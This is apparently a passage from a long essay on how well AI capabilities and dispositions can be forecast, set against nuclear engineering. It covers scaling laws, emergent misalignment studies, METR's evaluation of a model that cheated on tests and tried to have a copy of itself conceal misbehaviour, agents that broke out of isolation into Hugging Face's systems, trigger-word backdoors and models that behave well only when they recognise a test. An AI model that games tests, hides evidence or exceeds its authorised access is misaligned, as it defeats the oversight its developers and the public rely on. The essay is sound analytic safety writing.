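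In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the network gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who looked only at the score would see a sudden jump, even though the network's accuracy on each token improved steadily.

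*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and others, 2024) examines a related problem with scores on multiple-choice tests. To predict these scores, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a network will give to the wrong options as well as the correct one, because the network gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. For example, a network might give the correct option 30% and the likeliest wrong option 25%, then give them 40% and 45% after more training. It would now get the question wrong, even though its probability for the correct option had gone up.

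Better measures help forecasters but don't make every ability predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises later work as showing that carefully chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity. An all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since a program with one wrong token often won't run.

Chance explains some of the remaining jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained networks of the same size from different random starting weights. On some tasks, most networks either did well or failed, with few in between. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but the scores of individual networks could still jump. They found the same pattern with continuous measures such as the loss on the task, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation.

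*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked inside networks of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each, to find out why new abilities appear. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at random points in training, when a network learned which earlier tokens to pay attention to for the task. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the result may not carry over to large ones. If it does, an average score of 30% across several runs could mean that three in ten networks can do the task reliably and the rest can't do it at all. In that case, a developer who trains the large network only once can forecast the probability that it will have the ability, but not whether it will.

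### How often do forecasts of capability work?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had reported reliable scaling. As the networks' loss fell, scores followed a simple curve on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

They also found that small choices could reverse a conclusion. To compare networks trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure each network's loss on the same separate text. For a set of questions about conversations, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether that separate text was ordinary web pages or computer code. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three showed clearly different trends. On one test of common sense, the score followed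 a clean curve in one study and went up and down in the other.

The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores fitted one family of curves in one set of experiments, not a success rate for forecasts. A forecaster with a more flexible method might do better on the remaining tasks. Lourie and colleagues say that their result applies to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. They also point out that some trends seemed to be missing only because the networks covered too narrow a range of losses.

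More recent methods have smaller errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the scores of other networks. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. But the method extrapolates from observed scores, so a developer needs some results before using it. Nobody can fully explain the forecasting network or the formula it replaces.

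Forecasting is harder for tasks on which every small network does no better than guessing, because their scores show no trend to extend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a law that predicts accuracy directly from computing power, but only once networks score above chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get around this condition by giving the networks hints, since a small network that can't solve a problem alone may solve it when shown part of the answer. It fits one formula to accuracy at different levels of computing power and hints, then sets the hints to zero to forecast how a large network will do unaided. This method assumes that accuracy with hints and accuracy without them are related in the same way at every network size.

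Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast of a combined score on 22 tasks. For each of 17 of these tasks, the researchers fitted one curve from computing power to the loss on the correct answers and another from that loss to accuracy. They averaged the results and scaled the average up to the full set. For a network left out of every fit, they predicted a score of 0.3837 and observed 0.3865, an error of less than 1%. The test was at small scale, since the network had used nearly 500 times less computing power than Chinchilla.

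Averaging over tasks makes performance easier to predict because sudden gains on different tasks come at different model sizes and combine into a smooth rise. The loss may be smooth for the same reason, since it is an average over an enormous number of tokens. One proposed explanation of scaling laws is that a network learns many separate skills, the most commonly useful ones first, and that their combined effect on the loss follows a power law. If so, the loss can be predictable even when individual abilities are not, and an accurate forecast of an average is little help in predicting a particular dangerous ability, which could appear early or late without changing the average much.

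The training data matter as well. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that networks whose main training used the same data have much the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. Developers often change the data between generations, and they add later phases of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that these later phases can bring out abilities the network already had in some form, so networks that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely in what they do. Even an accurate forecast based on the main phase can therefore miss an ability of the finished product.

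### Towards a physics of learning

A theory that explained the scaling constants would better justify these forecasts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, distinguishes "math-like" theories, which prove exact results under idealised conditions, from "physics-like" ones, which use approximations and experiments to find rules that work well enough. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a physics-like theory is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They see complexity as the obstacle, since researchers already have access to the weights and the equations.

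Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so the whole network can do no more than a single multiplication could. Learning is still complicated, because the layers' weights multiply one another. In the simplest case, a two-layer network starts with small, equal weights and has to learn a pattern of strength s. The strength u that it has learned so far changes as

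du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is very slow while u is close to zero, then speeds up, and finally levels off as u approaches s. A pattern half as strong takes roughly twice as long to learn, so the network learns the strongest patterns first and the others later, in sudden steps. Abrupt learning can therefore be derived from first principles for this network, although it is far simpler than any chatbot.

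Another solvable case is a network whose layers are infinitely wide. With the usual starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, and theorists can calculate the final result exactly. But the network's internal representations of its input also stay almost the same, whereas real networks learn new ones, so the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Theorists have found another way of scaling the weights that lets an infinitely wide network learn new representations. This work has had practical uses, including rules for carrying settings such as the learning rate from a small network to a large one.

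Some results also hold for realistic networks. Suppose the loss near a minimum is shaped like a valley with curvature λ. A training step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights should move further and further from the minimum. In experiments with image-recognition networks, the steepest curvature climbs during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. It stops climbing because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists can't yet explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

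Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses two measured properties of the text to calculate the exponent for data.

One property is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. It falls roughly as n^−β (this β is different from Hoffmann's). The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that further context could still remove falls as n^−γ, where n is now the number of preceding tokens already seen.

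In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured connections is about 1/√P. A network can learn from a connection only if it stands out from the noise, which means that n^−β has to be larger than P^−1/2. The longest useful distance is therefore

n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns everything within that distance, the removable part of its loss depends only on the context it can't yet use, and falls as

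(n*)^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These values give an exponent of 0.185, so doubling the text removes about 12% of the removable loss. For Wikipedia articles, they predicted an exponent of 0.141. They then trained networks of two common designs on different amounts of text, and the observed slopes agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range.

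This is the nearest thing so far to calculating a critical mass from cross-sections, but it falls short in three ways. First, the researchers estimated γ from the losses of networks they had trained on the same text, because there are too many possible contexts to measure it by counting. Networks of different designs gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Second, the theory gives only the slope of the curve, whereas the critical mass formula gave a number of kilograms. Third, the useful distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading systems can take in more than 100,000.

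Other theorists disagree about where the power law comes from. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives it from known regularities in word frequencies, under assumptions that Cagnetta and colleagues call highly stylised. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether it comes from power laws in the data. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, its experiments found power laws even when networks learned from random walks on a graph, where the data had no obvious power law.

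Sceptics of the programme object that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and that the networks they can solve are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers began studying today's large networks only recently, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but hope that theories of its parts will be useful sooner.

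A more serious objection for safety is that a theory of weights and averages may be too far removed from behaviour. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, with interpretability in between. They also write that the field emphasises "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", so even a successful theory would not by itself provide a risk bound.

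The physicist Dan Roberts is more optimistic about understanding networks through physics. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, he compares a network to a gas, whose pressure physicists can explain without following each molecule. He also says that nobody knows why ChatGPT answers a particular prompt with one sentence rather than another. This limits the analogy, because a single reply can contain the instructions for a weapon, whereas an engineer designing a boiler never needs to know where one molecule will go.

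## What is found out only by testing or inspecting a trained network?

Developers can forecast a network's loss, and sometimes its average score on a group of tasks, before they train it. They can't yet forecast its dispositions in the same way. A disposition is how the network tends to behave when several responses are possible, such as whether it answers honestly or keeps to the limits its users set. Developers learn about dispositions mostly by running the trained network, and in the best-studied case the result surprised the people who ran it.

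### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. The flaws were neither requested nor mentioned in the answers. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the team expected.

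It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a contract killing to a user fed up with their husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

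Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. The team therefore suspects that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Another model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so but showed no broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests, so a developer who checked only for refusals could easily have judged it safe.

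Misalignment also depended on the form of the question. When the team asked for answers inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, misalignment rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. They could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request, so a tester who didn't know the word would find nothing wrong.

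### Had anyone expected it?

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, wrote in a post quoted by Boing Boing (2025) that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) take the experts' failure to predict the result as a sign of how poorly people understand what networks learn from their training data.

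Some people said they had expected emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the reactions, quotes one who thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine people in one area would do so in others. The commentary argues that most people who claimed to have expected it were not accurately describing what they had thought beforehand.

The survey is modest evidence. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and people rating one item in a long list may think about it less carefully than they would about a single forecast. But he also knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect. It is easy to argue afterwards that bad training spreads, but that doesn't explain why the rate was 20% in one model and close to zero in another.

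### How regular is the effect?

In later experiments, the effect was less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 openly available models, training each twice from different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in only one run. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team chose its eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6% instead of 20%.

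Schreiber and Goldstein disagree with Betley and colleagues about whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment. Betley's team found that in one 32-billion-parameter model, the coding skill and the misalignment developed too closely together for this to work. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each network during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than a network trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

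This is useful, but "not significantly worse" doesn't mean unharmed. Their test collects 720 answers from each network. If a behaviour occurs in one answer in a thousand, the chance that none of 720 independent answers shows it is

0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.49

so the test would miss it about half the time.

A cure can also depend on accidental features of the data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar cure that seemed almost immediate, but the researchers found that a difference in response length explained most of it. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned.

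### Why a test score is not a constant

A cross-section also depends on experimental conditions, chiefly the energy of the neutrons. But the wartime physicists knew to control the energy, and once they specified it, any laboratory with uranium-235 should have found the same value. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a network's test score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's latest flagship model, released in September 2026, with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test and manage what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between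 moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on how much reasoning the tester allows with the Standard harness, where a little reasoning did worse than none, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models under equal conditions and the second to see how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it, so readers need to know which one produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score is about thirteen times Sol's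 on that comparison and eight times Sol's when both models use the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the test setup affects the older model's score.

In the same tests, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even when they solved a game.

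A tester also has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

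METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval as wide as 13 to 11,400 because few long tasks were left. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

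Los Alamos also began with a wide range of estimates for the critical mass, but better measurements narrowed it because there was one true value. More runs of the same tasks would not make METR's three figures converge, because they measure different things. METR adds that the rate of cheating probably depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

Tests of behaviour have an extra difficulty, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment shifts substantially when different judges or cut-offs are used to score the same answers.

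### When a network recognises the test

A good result is harder to trust if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not say how often this occurred. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR finds it fairly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because a developer who notices cheating would probably also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot show whether a model with a clean result is safer or just harder to catch. Finding that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

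Inspecting a network's internals can give more direct evidence that a model recognises a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, studies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never mention. During some safety tests, these concepts included words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed them from the model's internal computations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. Its good behaviour in those tests therefore depended partly on treating the situation as unreal.

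### Behaviour that developers discovered late

Anthropic trained "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, including dangerous ones, to find out what a model could do without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended and had not known about while using the models in its work.

A more serious case occurred from 11 to 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would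 score them. The test revealed a disposition in the agents, but it also caused real harm.

When OpenAI announced its next model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it called Astra its best-aligned model so far and mentioned a new evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. Such a test can catch a repeat of a known failure. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

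OpenAI learned about GPT-6.1 by testing the actual product before relying on it, as Segrè did with plutonium-240. In the Hugging Face case, it learned from an accident, as Hanford's operators did with xenon. Testing first is much better, but in both cases OpenAI had already trained the model, and tests on a finished network can themselves be dangerous if the network can act on the outside world.

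### Could interpretability supply the missing theory?

Testing would matter less if researchers could tell from a network's internal computations how it tends to behave. Interpretability research tries to do this, and emergent misalignment has become one of the main cases it studies.

Researchers can inspect a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They applied one with 2.1 million features to a middle layer of GPT-4o and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added these to the original model's activations one at a time and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

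The most powerful was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features become less active at the same time, and that restoring some of them also realigns the model.

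Evans suggests that insecure code strengthens such a feature because the network is adjusting the character of the assistant it plays. An assistant that is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would have few precedents in the text the network learned from, so a generally malicious one fits the new examples more easily. Soligo and colleagues have some evidence for this. To teach a network bad behaviour in only one narrow area, they had to add a penalty that discouraged wider changes. The general solution achieved a lower loss and was more stable when they disturbed it.

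Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the talk of personas. They asked whether the original network's activations reveal which questions will later bring out harmful answers. For each of 822 questions they compared the activations a with the average activations c for the fine-tuning examples, using the distance

d = 1 − (a · c)/(|a||c|)

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the network and had another model score its answers for harmfulness. Questions closer to the training examples produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of network and training data. A value of −1 would mean that distance put the questions in perfect order. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before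 fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a network's answers would be afterwards.

This comes close to a forecast, but the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the distance predicts changes in harmfulness. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the noise, and they report the layer of each network with the best correlation. The distance also ranks questions but doesn't give a rate of harm, so a developer would still have to train and test the network to learn whether the problem was serious. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to a question, the distance no longer predicted the change in harmfulness. A more complex measure did better, but they had to fit it to answers from the already fine-tuned network.

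Other experiments by Li and colleagues weaken the conclusion by Soligo's team that networks fine-tuned on different harmful data develop the same internal direction for misalignment. Li's team took a network trained on bad medical advice and removed the misalignment direction found in that network, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Rewriting the training examples in a different format without changing their content roughly halved the effect. These experiments are weaker evidence against Wang's result, which concerned features in GPT-4o; Li's team tested smaller open models.

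*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for components that fine-tuned networks have in common. It ranked the attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use, and found three of the top five in the same places in every fine-tuned network it examined. This doesn't establish that the heads do the same job in each network. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason for such broad effects as an open question.

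Gurnee and colleagues have a method that isn't tied to one kind of failure. At each token, every layer of a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, which later layers read and add to. The researchers calculate how a small change in h at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at that token and at later ones, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

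Multiplying h by J_ℓ gives a rough estimate of its effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a ranking of words that h tends to make the model say at some point, even if the model never says them in this conversation. Averaging J_ℓ across texts is meant to remove effects peculiar to one text. Gurnee's team calls the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in a program it was reading and planted instructions in some search results. When the model counted to five, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared internally, though it wrote neither. In two models that the researchers had trained to misbehave, the lens picked up words that fitted the hidden behaviour, such as "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced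 a small example on an open model.

The lens can't read most of the features in the model's activations, and its output is largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It finds only concepts that fit in a single token, although the team has extensions for longer phrases. The team considers it approximate and incomplete. With everything the lens can read suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with complex reasoning. The readable part therefore seems important for deliberate planning, and a harmful habit that needs no planning might never show up there.

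Nobody used interpretability to predict emergent misalignment before Betley's team saw it. Researchers have since had some smaller successes. Wang and colleagues report that their toxic persona feature sometimes gave them earlier warning of misalignment caused by a training procedure than their ordinary tests did. However, they were looking for a known problem, using a feature they had found by studying misaligned models.

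Gurnee's team predicted that if a model reasons silently using the same representations it uses for speech, training it to say the right thing when interrupted should also improve its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles if asked to stop and reflect, and its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved even though they hadn't trained it on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its internal states, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

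Here the researchers used a theory of the network's internals to predict a new result and then confirmed it, as physicists might. They predicted the direction of the change but not its size, and they had chosen the behaviour in advance. Finding a disposition that nobody has thought to look for is harder. The J-lens might help, because it lists whatever words come up instead of checking for a particular one, but it can only be used on a network that has already been trained.

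## Do nuclear analogies overstate how well AI risk can be bounded?

Developers learn about a network's dispositions mostly after training it, so comparing AI development to nuclear engineering may overstate how much they can foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of the first reactor to argue this. Other writers have instead tried to apply the nuclear industry's numerical risk limits to AI, which raises the question of where the numbers would come from.

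### A pile without Fermi

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* lists precautions the Chicago team did not take. The pile had no containment building, and Compton never asked the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile was safe anyway because Fermi understood it. He knew the limit up to which delayed neutrons would keep the reaction's growth slow, and he stopped well short of it.

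They apply this to AI by arguing that some processes change character at a threshold, and that people can work safely near one only if they know where it is and what happens beyond it. AI may well have such a threshold, they argue, and nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. They conclude that developers who keep building more powerful systems will at some unknown point cause something far worse than irradiating Chicago.

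Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi could have been wrong. His team let the neutron intensity rise about 16,000-fold. If some unknown effect had increased k along with the intensity, the pile might have run away before anyone could put the cadmium back. They mention Castle Bravo as an example of such a surprise. They still think the experiment was arguably worth the risk in wartime, since it endangered a city and not the human species. But because Fermi's understanding made success likely rather than certain, the standard they set for AI can't be certainty either, and they don't say how much understanding would be enough.

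Poor understanding does not by itself show that danger is likely. In Lohn's example of the die, the observer can't see some of the faces, so she can't rule out a higher probability of rolling a star, but the unseen faces give her no more evidence that she will roll one. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection with an imaginary dialogue about a pile of bricks that nobody understands. Simplicio sees no reason to worry while scientists can't agree where the threshold is, and Salviati answers that this disagreement should worry him more. Salviati also has evidence of danger, because he has noticed that the bricks heat up when brought together, and every mathematical model he knows of such a process has a mode in which it explodes.

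The argument about AI needs similar evidence. AI systems that speed up AI research, and so help build their own successors, might provide it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi describes a September 2026 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, warn that this research may soon be automated. That would be a real feedback loop. But rapid improvement isn't harmful in itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the resulting systems would have dangerous aims and that nobody could stop them. In his review of their book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considers the case unproven.

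So the comparison with Chicago is a good argument against claims that AI risk has already been bounded, but much weaker evidence that the risk is high.

### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

Modern power reactors produce billions of watts of heat, far more than Fermi's pile. Understanding the chain reaction isn't enough to assess their risk, because pumps, valves and operators also fail. Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts into the probability of an accident.

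An event tree starts with something going wrong and multiplies by the probability that each successive safeguard fails. Here is a simplified example with invented figures. A reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, a rate of 0.05 per year. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time, and a last cooling system that needs neither generator and fails 10% of the time. The core is damaged only if all three fail, so the rate of core damage is

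0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

or once in 500,000 years. A real assessment adds up a very large number of such sequences.

Operators can check the inputs without waiting 500,000 years, because they test their generators regularly and a probability of 2% is easy to measure. Multiplying moderately small probabilities, each supported by data, gives a very small one that no experiment could measure directly.

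This works only if the failures are independent or the engineer knows how dependent they are. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as a flood. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023, which makes the rate of core damage nearly six times as high. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

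### The accident record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal of at most one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have recommended the same figure for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A rate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years would predict about two. Five cores have melted in the major accidents: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. Some smaller early reactors also partially melted.

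The record is not as bad as five accidents against an expected two makes it look. If accidents were independent and two were expected, five or more would occur about 5% of the time. But the three at Fukushima had one cause, and if they are counted as one, the total is three, and three or more would occur about 32% of the time. The goal is also newer than many of the reactors, and the Soviet designers of Chernobyl never worked to it. The fleet's accident rate has therefore been somewhat worse than one per 10,000 reactor-years, or perhaps about equal to it. Its history cannot confirm a rate of one per ten million, because 20,000 reactor-years is too short to test a rate that low, and several accidents have already happened.

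The calculations have had problems too. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind for American reactors, estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. Three years later, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, but couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, so it was a better guide to what needed fixing than critics had thought, whether or not its overall estimate was right.

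### Reactor limits for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants governments to hold AI to limits like those for reactors. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year. Because extinction is far worse, he sets the limit for extinction risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports a larger figure, "a factor of 10 to 50 million".

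The ratio depends on which figures are used. The 2025 interview also gives the probabilities of catastrophe stated by two chief executives, 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dividing these by Russell's limits gives ratios from 10 million to 250 million. These ratios also compare unlike quantities, because Russell's limits are annual and the executives' figures are not. Barak's complaint about percentages without analysis behind them applies to the estimates of AI risk.

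The nuclear figure is also uncertain. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's example as a meltdown risk of one in a million per year, ten times the one in ten million given in the interview. Both figures are far stricter than the American goal of one in 10,000. Designers of some newer reactors calculate rates below one in a million, but those rates come from risk assessments, not observation. Listeners who think the nuclear industry has achieved one in ten million will overestimate how well anyone has bounded reactor risk, as well as AI risk.

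Russell's main proposal doesn't depend on the ratio. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. As a minimum, he asked for proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI's agents violated the second condition in July 2026, when they broke into computers at Hugging Face.

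Stuart Russell would let the limit on risk depend on the harm. In Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, he suggested that an AI system might acceptably impersonate a human once a month, while the limit for extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million per year. He said technology companies respond that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so nobody may impose one. He answered that this argument wouldn't be well received if it were made about nuclear power.

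It wouldn't, but the companies' statement may still be true. A reactor designer who has to meet a limit can calculate the risk and improve the design until it is low enough. If no AI developer can do a credible calculation, the same limit works as a ban until someone finds out how. Russell seems willing to accept that. A government that adopted the limit expecting developers to comply within a year or two would have been misled by the nuclear comparison.

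### Where would the probabilities come from?

An event tree for an AI agent escaping from its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it is tested) might have four steps: the agent tries to get out, the sandbox fails to contain it, monitoring fails to catch it in time, and the escape leads to serious harm. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor.

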